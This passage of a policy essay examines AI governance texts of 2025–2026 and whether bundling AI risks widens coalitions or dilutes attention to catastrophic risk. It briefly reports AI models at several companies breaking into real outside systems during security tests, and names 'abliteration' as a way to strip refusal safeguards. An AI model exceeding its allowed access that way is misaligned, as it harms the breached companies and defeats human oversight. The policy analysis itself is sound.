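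Catastrophic risk did come up in Geneva, where a UN scientific panel presented its first report. In a group interview before the meeting, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". His co-chair, Maria Ressa, spoke of an "information Armageddon", and the diplomats leading the Dialogue worried about countries that AI would leave behind. The interview presents the three concerns together without ranking them.

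The warning about catastrophe did not reach the four areas of convergence that the diplomats later drew from the meeting. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives them as follows:

- AI has great promise for development, but also wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
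- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A summary by co-chairs is also weaker evidence of agreement than a signed text. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared the delegations' own statements and found that human rights divided them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly mentioned human rights law, but the term did not appear in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it. The paper also found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

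People outside government also merged risks. In Geneva, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who co-led the session on safety, called for precaution "for the most severe risks and the most vulnerable groups, such as children", which combines how severe a harm is with who suffers it. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs for a list of prohibitions, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The list ranged from biometric mass surveillance and social scoring to AI that adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. The CBRN item would address catastrophic misuse, but the list had no item on AI systems escaping control.

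Smaller forums had not yet turned to frontier risks either. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed commitments on child safety at Evian that summer and otherwise concentrated on supply chains, sharing incident reports and AI infrastructure. A few months later, several of its members signed much narrower texts.

### The incidents of summer 2026 and two texts on frontier AI

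Several AI companies disclosed serious incidents in those months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions had described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported similar cases at Meta and Google. In mid-September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, wrote that the company heads cited risks "from loss of control to cyberattacks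 to bioterrorism".

On September 21, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round the safeguards in tests, exploited weaknesses in software and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no company, but the description matches the incidents of the summer. The text does not mention bias, privacy, disinformation or jobs.

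The leaders made three sets of demands:

1. Companies should publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

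Even this text has a clause on access, in which the leaders wrote that countries must address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Unlike the Bletchley Declaration's list of everyday risks, which gives governments further harms to deal with, this clause limits how they may deal with frontier risks. A licensing system that kept advanced models out of poor countries, for example, would conflict with it. The second set of demands makes the idea somewhat more concrete, because a country with no evaluators of its own could not check a developer's assurances.

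The 22 first signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission, with two from Finland. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. Most of the world's frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the first signatories were mostly asking for controls on companies outside their own jurisdictions. By November 20, 32 states and the Commission supported the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

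France then organised a text that developers could also sign. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on November 9, some by video. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government's version is titled the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Both texts reaffirm an interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and refer to the Call for Control as part of the groundwork.

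The signatories in Paris were more exact about frontier risks than those at Bletchley. They agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating models, with a focus on misuse in "the cyber and CBRN domains" and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The text still puts misuse and loss of control in one sentence and one framework without ranking them, so this pair is at step 2 on the scale from merging to separation. The text leaves out most other risks.

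The later commitments separate the two risks a little more. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models they operate, including during training and internal use, which mainly addresses loss of control. They also acknowledged the danger that people could remove a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", a technique that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. That danger mainly concerns misuse of models with published weights. The signatories wanted to address it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but did not explain how.

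The signatories used one broad label without defining it when they called for alert systems to prevent "cascading systemic risks" and channels for employees to report "systemic risks". Official texts use the term in several senses, so an employee who wanted to report biased results would not know whether the protection applied.

The reported number of signatories kept changing. The Dutch government listed nine states and nine companies on November 10. On the same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which was not on the Dutch list. Ten days later the UN gave 17 states and ten developers. By November 23, Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Five of the nine states on the Dutch list had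 been among the first supporters of the Call for Control, and Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone were new. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk. The wording largely supports the criticism. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines, penalties, or level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Google and Meta, had gone further on that last point. They promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

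Outsiders can still check some of the promises made in Paris. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and anyone will be able to see whether a developer has done this. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles to enter markets. Such a rule would give the text real force but would need laws that the signatories did not promise to pass.

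It is hard to tell how much of the new wording came from a choice to write narrower texts and how much came from the incidents. The Geneva meeting took place in early July, before Anthropic's first disclosure on July 30, and the Call for Control came after all of the reports. The Geneva meeting was also open to every UN member, while the Call for Control began with two Nordic leaders and those willing to join them. A similar group might have signed a similar text without the incidents, or alarm over them might have produced tougher language even in a broad declaration.

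### Bridgetown joins safety to inclusion and capacity

Fear of advanced AI did not lead every forum to narrow its subject. The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on November 23, provides a partial check because it took place after the same incidents but had a broader agenda. Global Issues reported that one of its roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

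谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, quotes Mia Mottley, prime minister of the host country, Barbados, as saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable. Her reason is that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. According to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. This gap helps explain Mottley's claim, since a government without such a team may have nobody to act on a warning about a dangerous model.

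Language also connects the two subjects. Just before the summit, the UN's scientific panel reported that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developers rarely tested. Paying for tests in those languages would both support inclusion and help prevent misuse.

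The connection is weaker for other parts of the agenda. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports a proposal for regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Governments could use these chips to test models for dangerous behaviour, but also for crop forecasts or tax records. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. As Xinhua describes it, the call does not reserve any of the money for safety work.

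In a video message, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Spreading AI faster can conflict with keeping it safe when a new user adopts a system that nobody has tested in local conditions.

When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, Mottley said yes, and wanted that power to be a condition of sale. The switch would protect Barbados against a system that caused harm there, and would give a small customer some leverage over a large foreign supplier, but it would not stop the same system in the country where the developer runs it.

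The narrower texts also influenced the meeting. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland was a sponsor of the narrow Call for Control. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. But the Finnish ministry described the summit's main message more broadly, as human-centric, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits.

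Bridgetown's wording is limited evidence of agreement between states, because the organisers planned for calls to action and pledges rather than a negotiated text. By 谭's count, more than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil groups took part. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. None of these people had to accept specific wording on their government's behalf, so their attendance does not show that they supported the call.

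Guterres told reporters that the summit was calling on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these measures alone. Gill had described the framework beforehand as something countries could build their own safety systems on, rather than a treaty or regulation. Guterres asked states to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

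## Does merging widen coalitions?

The argument that merging widens coalitions is plausible. A trade unionist who fears mass layoffs and a biologist who fears engineered pathogens can both sign a document that mentions both dangers without ranking them. If it ranked them, at least one would have to sign something they think is wrong. It is harder to tell how many signatures this explains, because people also sign more readily when a text commits them to little.

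### Agreeing on words and agreeing on measures

Lawyers and judges make such compromises all the time. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls them "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle one question and leave deeper or more detailed ones open. Sometimes they agree on a principle but not on what it requires, as people who all favour racial equality may disagree about affirmative action. At other times they agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. Three people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine.

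People who sign a declaration in favour of "trustworthy AI" agree on a principle, whereas people who jointly demand an off switch agree on a measure, which they might support because they fear runaway AI, criminals or an unreliable supplier. Sunstein points out that when people agree on a principle, others who took no part in the deal usually have to decide what it means. Legislators, for example, have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules must be "reasonable" or "feasible".

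In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about far more capable future systems. For instance, both groups might support stricter norms for publishing risky research, one to prevent misinformation and abuse of vulnerable people, the other to prevent the open development of dangerous advanced AI. Stix and Maas recommended such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

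Stix and Maas also warn against agreeing on statements too vague to be policy, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development." A certification scheme with named safety tests would be a real policy. People who settle for a vague statement stop arguing about their differences and get no policy in return. Most official declarations since Bletchley are closer to vague statements than to real policies. Stix and Maas were writing about scholars, who mostly want the same thing from governments. Governments compete with one another, so a vague statement may be all they can agree on.

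A vague term can still help build a coalition. The political scientists Béland and Cox call ideas "coalition magnets" when their several meanings attract groups with different interests and skilled organisers use them to bring those groups together. Their three examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. But a word that attracts one government can put off another, as "inclusive" and "sustainable" reportedly put off the US at the 2025 Paris summit.

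Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello's *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* compares a success and a failure in the European Union. The European Commission promoted a "Europe of Knowledge" in education policy, and member states came to see cooperation as a way to pursue their own aims. In asylum policy, the Commission appealed to "solidarity", but governments distrusted what the word would mean in practice and did not agree on a new system for distributing asylum seekers. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello conclude that a term with many meanings works only where there is trust and a habit of cooperation, though they offer the two cases as illustrations, not a rigorous test. That condition would be hard to meet at AI summits, where the US and China attend as rivals.

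Negotiators can also win support by trading one issue for another, which political scientists call issue linkage. In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament.

Linkage can change a coalition. In an invented example, three governments each give every clause a value, positive if they gain from it and negative if they lose, and sign if their total is above zero.

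| | Weapons clause only | Access clause only | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Government B | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Government C | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Who signs | A and C | B | A and B |

Adding access to the weapons text brings in B but loses C, so the number of signatories stays at two. If C had the most advanced AI companies, the exchange could be bad even for B.

In many summit declarations, governments trade few real concessions. "Recognising" the risk of bias commits a government to almost nothing, so drafters can keep adding such phrases without losing signatories. For the same reason, signing is weak evidence that a government will do anything about the risk.

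### More members, weaker promises?

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program". If every important party must consent, and each judges an agreement only on its own merits, the group can do no more than its least enthusiastic member will accept. Issue linkage can remove the second condition, since a reluctant government might accept stricter rules on weapons in exchange for help with computing power.

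Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, made a related argument about membership. In a simplified version of their model, eleven countries share a body of water. Country 1 wants the least pollution and country 11 would allow the most. Members choose a single limit by majority vote and must all accept it, so the middle member gets the limit it prefers. That member is country 6 if all eleven join, but country 3 if only the first five do, which makes the limit much stricter.

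The model is about the number of members in a coalition, while merging adds subjects. The model is relevant to merging if the added subjects bring in governments that care less about catastrophic risk, because those governments would also help decide what the text requires on catastrophic risk.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the result depends on making every country follow the same limit. Suppose the eleven countries prefer limits of 1 to 11 units of pollution, and each pollutes up to the common limit of 6. The total is 66 units, the same as with no treaty, because the cleanest countries now pollute more. Real treaties often set different limits, as the Kyoto Protocol did by giving each member its own target for greenhouse gases. In Gilligan's model, a reluctant country can join with a modest target while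 the others keep their strict ones, so a larger group may achieve more.

Gilligan's solution can apply to what each signatory of a declaration promises to do, but not to the declaration's wording, which is the same for everyone who signs. At Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to set their own risk thresholds, so a cautious company could choose a strict one and a careless company a loose one.

Evidence from trade supports the pessimists. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge tested the idea with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Any trade between members above that prediction can count as an effect of membership. The effect shrank as more countries joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, and eventually became statistically insignificant.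 But the countries that joined late may have had less to gain, and an AI declaration is a much weaker instrument than a trade agreement.

A broad, weak text may also be a first step toward a stronger one. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not promise to cut any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to make cuts. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expected it would work better to start with a few committed members instead and admit others later.

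Commitments on severe AI risk became firmer between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then disappeared from the next summit's statement, in Paris. Weak initial commitments can become stronger if the next host wants them to, but the host changes every time.

### Texts from outside government

Governments may sign a declaration to please a host or an ally. Campaigners and scientists have fewer such reasons, so their open letters are more useful for comparing the dangers a text lists with the people who support it.

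More than 100 organisations objected to the Bletchley summit's narrow agenda in a letter to Britain's prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter two days before the summit in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. In 2025, CeSIA and The Future Society, both AI policy groups, organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the other two large texts, the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025 and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. Also in March 2026, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, joined scientists in a shorter appeal, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*.

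| Text | Dangers named | Demand | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on Bletchley, Oct. 2023 | Dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling, surveillance, the power of large companies | A seat for affected communities, action on present harms | More than 100 organisations |
| Red lines call, Sept. 2025 | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, unemployment, rights violations, loss of human control | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations |
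| Superintelligence statement, Oct. 2025 | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, loss of control, national security risks, extinction | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | More than 700 people at launch, 71,390 signatures by July 2026 |
| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Lost jobs, harm to children, concentrated power, lost privacy, loss of control | 33 principles, including the same ban | 908 people and 313 organisations by December 2026 |
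| The Elders' call, March 2026 | Weapons, surveillance, discrimination, misinformation, energy and water use | Regulation, and a broader idea of AI safety | 16 people |

The best evidence that merging widens coalitions is Connected by Data, the British campaign group that coordinated the Bletchley letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. In 2023 it complained that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. In 2025 it signed the red lines call alongside the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI, which are mainly concerned with catastrophe. The call lists pandemics and the loss of human control together with unemployment and human rights. Connected by Data had rejected a narrow agenda, but it supported this broader one even though it included the risks the group had called remote.

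However, two years had passed, and AI systems had become much more capable. The call also asks for little that could divide its supporters. Its organisers say they endorse no specific red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. In the workshops they held afterwards, six subjects kept coming up: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Unemployment, which the call names, was not among them. Someone who signed because of unemployment may find that the eventual agreement does nothing about it.

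The superintelligence statement drew a wide coalition in a different way. Its organisers combined several reasons for a single demand, so people with different concerns could support it. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the first signatories, along with President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the Vatican's AI expert. The Center for AI Safety, which is sympathetic to the statement, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the list of names supports that claim.

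The Center for AI Safety had organised a narrower text in 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were mainly AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The 2025 statement named more fears and drew more kinds of people, which fits the claim that merging widens coalitions. But AI had spread to many more workplaces and homes by then, so a statement about extinction alone might also have drawn a wider group in 2025.

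Two texts that the Future of Life Institute published less than five months apart allow a closer comparison. The 2026 declaration repeats the earlier text's ban on superintelligence almost word for word and adds 32 other principles, ranging from chatbot labels to criminal penalties for executives. Bannon, Rice and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both, so the institute did not need the longer list to bring left and right together. Nor did it need to add more popular measures to win voters' support for the ban. In a poll of 1,004 likely US voters published with the declaration, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, close to the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI.

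The longer list may have done more to attract organisations. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical leaders and a conservative family institute among the supporters. A teachers' union can show its members the clauses on children. But the coalition also wrote the declaration together in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, and people tend to support a text they helped write, whatever it covers.

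Support for such a long list can also be loose. Signatories of one such list, the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also supported their "spirit" in a separate statement and added eight policies of its own, starting with stronger labour rights. The AFL-CIO had signed the 2023 letter against the Bletchley agenda, so its institute's support is another sign that a broad text can win over critics of a narrow one. The institute did not say whether it supports the ban on superintelligence.

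The Elders' call fits the mechanism less neatly. Its signatories wrote that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". They include Bengio and Russell, who have warned about loss of control for years, and Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, who are known for studying AI's social effects. The call mentions catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks but not loss of control. *Elders urge global co-operation* had used stronger language in May 2023, describing AI without global regulation as an existential threat to humanity. Bengio and Russell evidently didn't require the call to mention loss of control before they signed. They may have assumed that "AI safety" already covered it, or have valued the alliance more than the wording.

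The coalitions behind the five texts also overlap. Bengio and Russell signed all four of the later ones. The totals also depend on who could sign. The superintelligence total includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the red lines call is open only to people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". One text has 200 times as many names as another, but this is almost no evidence of which combination of risks is more attractive.

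Adding a group's subject to a summit declaration may also fail to address its complaint, because the host can do so without giving the group any say in the declaration. The groups behind the Bletchley letter objected to the guest list as well as the agenda. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, signed the letter even though the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it among the confirmed guests. In *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, the institute and other invited groups said that only a small part of civil society had been invited. Later summits took up jobs, energy and access, but Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* still describes civil society groups being given last-day slots in out-of-the-way rooms.

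### What the signatory counts can show

Judging by the official totals, merging seems to widen coalitions. The broad statements from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 had about 60 and 88 supporters, including international organisations. The two narrow texts of autumn 2026 were supported by 32 and 17 states by late November.

Invitations explain part of this. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that all 28 governments at Bletchley signed the declaration, along with the EU, so different wording could not have raised the total. The share of invited governments that signed would be a better measure, but the Call for Control had no fixed list of invitees. It was also only two months old in November and still gaining supporters.

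The texts also varied in strength, so a government might sign the voluntary New Delhi declaration but not the more demanding Call for Control, even if both covered the same risks.

The US signed the Bletchley text under President Biden and refused to sign the Paris text under President Trump, so comparing the two cannot show whether the wording or the change of government mattered. The Paris and New Delhi texts are a fairer comparison because both were broad and both came under Trump. The US refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, so breadth cannot explain the difference. A narrower list would probably not have won American support for the Call for Control. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day after the Call's launch, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*.

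Britain's choices are also hard to explain by which risks each document listed. It refused to sign the Paris statement partly over national security, then signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not address national security much more fully. It later joined the narrower Paris Call.

Governments signed only seven of the ten official texts compared earlier. With seven cases, a correlation between the number of risks in a text and the number of signatories would have to exceed about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% test of significance, even if the texts were otherwise alike. But they also had different hosts, guest lists and demands, the US administration changed between them, and many of the same governments signed several. The totals are therefore compatible with added subjects attracting more governments, driving some away, or having no effect.

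A coalition's share of the activity being regulated may be a better measure than the number of countries in it. When the Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989, only 29 states and the European Community had joined, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82% of the world's use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The US and China, home to most frontier AI developers, both signed the New Delhi declaration, which set out nothing specific for those developers to do, but neither backed the two narrow texts at their launch. Underdal's law would predict this pattern, but the American position on global governance would also produce it.

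The evidence from outside government is somewhat better. It supports a limited form of the coalition claim, which is that people with different fears will sign the same text, especially if it makes a single clear demand. Negotiating drafts would be more informative about governments than final totals, because they could show whether an added clause won over a delegation that had refused a narrower text.

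## Does merging draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

A broad text that wins more signatures could still leave people less concerned about the gravest dangers, or less able to work on them. Readers might worry less about each risk when a text lists many, and officials might have less time for each. A government that has promised progress on "AI safety" might also work on whatever is easiest and claim progress on all of it.

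These versions of the dilution claim need different evidence, because a minister might be as worried about engineered pathogens as before but never find time to discuss them.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Less worry | People who read about many risks rate catastrophe as less likely or less serious than people who read about catastrophe alone | Their ratings are the same or higher |
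| Less time | Meetings, hearings and staff hours on catastrophic risk fall after other risks join the agenda | The total time grows enough to keep those hours steady |
| Easy credit | Governments report progress under a broad label, mostly on the risk that is cheapest to address | Their reports cover hard risks as fully as easy ones |

### Do longer lists make readers worry less?

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described what they called the dilution effect. People who had a telling fact about a stranger made fairly extreme predictions about how that person would behave. When the researchers added irrelevant facts, the predictions became less extreme.

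An earlier experiment by James Shanteau, from 1975, shows the effect in a case with a known right answer. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Box A held 70% white beads and box B held 30%, and participants had to estimate the chance that the beads came from box A. The first two beads were white. If both boxes were equally likely at the start, the right answer was

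0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

The next two pairs were each a white and a red, which cancel each other out, so the right answer stayed at 84%. But the participants treated these uninformative pairs as a reason to be less sure. Their average estimate, already too low at 69.3%, fell to 64.0% after the first pair and 60.6% after the second.

A reader of a declaration might similarly judge the overall danger to be moderate if lines on energy use and digital skills follow a warning about engineered pathogens.

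Psychologists disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the ordinary rules of conversation. In its experiment, people judged a product from good or bad information, and irrelevant details weakened their judgements. People usually assume that what someone tells them is relevant, so they try to use it. This assumption is probably stronger for a declaration, since readers know that governments argued over the wording and may suppose that they included every item for a reason.

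Irrelevant details don't always weaken a judgement. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the result depends on whether the added details make a person seem more or less typical of a group. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence badly. On that account, people make the error when they see only the strong piece of evidence and guess at what is missing. If that is right, a declaration about loss of control alone could make its readers too worried, and a longer list of risks might correct that.

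A summit text also differs from the material in all these experiments. The participants used several clues to answer one question, but bias is not a clue about whether people will lose control of AI. The dilution effect probably applies better to someone who skims a declaration and comes away with a single impression of "AI risk" than to a biosecurity official who goes straight to the paragraph on pathogens.

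### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Another idea, the psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry", is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one threat leaves less for others. Covid-19 was a natural test of this idea, because it gave hundreds of millions of people a large new worry within weeks.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. The researchers asked people what they were thinking and worrying about, and measured how much Twitter and the news covered each threat. As Covid took up more attention, climate change got less, but worry about climate change did not fall. It tended to rise along with worry about Covid, and people's belief that the two problems were connected explained only part of this.

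A UK survey also found little sign of falling concern about the climate among 1,858 residents who answered in April 2019 and again in June 2020. But in about 124 million UK tweets that the researchers also studied, the number about climate change did fall, according to the British Psychological Society. Tweets about the climate also contained less fear and anger as Covid cases and deaths rose, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis would predict.

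The pandemic did so little to reduce worry about the climate that a few extra lines on bias probably won't do much to reduce worry about loss of control. The comparison may not hold, because most people had formed their views on climate change long before 2020, while many have barely thought about AI escaping human control, and a newer concern may be easier to displace. But the fall in attention is more troubling for anyone who believes the dilution claim, because officials can only work on what they have time to look at.

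### How much can officials attend to?

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner used about fifty years of American records, including congressional hearings, laws, budgets and newspaper coverage, to study how governments choose which problems to deal with. They argue that governments rarely lack information. Agencies, lobbyists, think tanks and researchers give them so much that the difficult task is deciding what to ignore.

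Government leaders can handle only a few problems at once. Jones and Baumgartner write that while leaders argue about whether taxes are fair, they may miss a decline in public health, and by the time they notice, they may need a large and sudden fix. Because each problem takes up space on the agenda, the same warning might lead to action in a quiet month but not in a busy one, even though nobody decided that the problem was unimportant.

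Suppose that leaders at a summit have two hours for AI risk. If they discuss only misuse and loss of control, each can have an hour. If they discuss ten subjects equally, each gets 12 minutes. But this assumes that the session would have lasted two hours either way. Leaders might have given a narrow subject only half an hour, or left it off the agenda, and a broad label such as "AI safety" could lead them to discuss catastrophic risk at meetings where it would not otherwise have come up.

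Leaders don't divide their time equally in practice either. Jones and Baumgartner argue that emotion plays a large part in deciding what gets attention. They point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after September 11, 2001 than had died in the attacks, yet most people would recoil from moving money from homeland security to traffic safety. Within a merged list, emotion probably favours risks with visible victims, such as children whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes. It can also favour catastrophic risk after a frightening event. The two narrow texts on frontier AI from autumn 2026 came soon after companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems.

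The limits are looser below the top level, where most problems stay with specialised committees, agencies and interest groups that can work side by side. Their work can depart far from public attention, as it did in American crime policy. Congressional hearings on crime peaked in the 1980s, when the fewest people called crime the country's most important problem. Spending on crime and justice kept rising through the 1990s even as crime fell. By then, agencies had programmes to run and professional groups to defend them.

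Dilution should therefore be worst in cabinets, leaders' meetings and small AI units, where the same few people handle everything. A biosecurity agency with its own staff can keep testing whether models can help with pathogens while ministers discuss jobs. But Jones and Baumgartner did not study international declarations, and they caution against general rules even for Congress. In social welfare, their third main case, the big new programmes began while poverty was falling, and legislators' ideology predicted hearings better than public concern did.

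### Taking credit for the easiest item

When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation through to the most extreme risks", as quoted in City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*. An institute with that remit could have spent a year comparing chatbots' answers about men and women, published the results and truthfully reported progress on AI safety. The remit would not have required it to find out whether a model could deceive its operators, a much harder question with a less certain answer.

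Merging the risks did not draw the institute's attention away from catastrophic risk. The institute put much of its effort into dangerous capabilities, and when the government renamed it in 2025, the institute dropped bias from its work and kept the extreme risks.

The easiest item to address can also be a catastrophic risk. A government can announce a research network on loss of control without upsetting voters, whereas making employers fix their hiring software means inspections, appeals and angry companies. The Bletchley promise to understand frontier risk better was also very easy to make. If governments get credit for doing whatever is easiest, they could therefore neglect bias as readily as catastrophic risk.

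To test this version, researchers could list everything a government reported under a broad label, estimate what each action cost, and check whether the cheap ones mostly address one risk. They would also need to compare the results with those of a similar government that made separate promises for each risk, because governments advertise cheap successes under narrow labels too.

### The charge that catastrophe crowds out present harms

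Many critics of AI companies believe instead that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender call wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat of AI, as opposed to its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Bender made a similar argument in May 2026 in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, accusing the companies of pointing at hypothetical dangers while their systems damage the environment and exploit workers.

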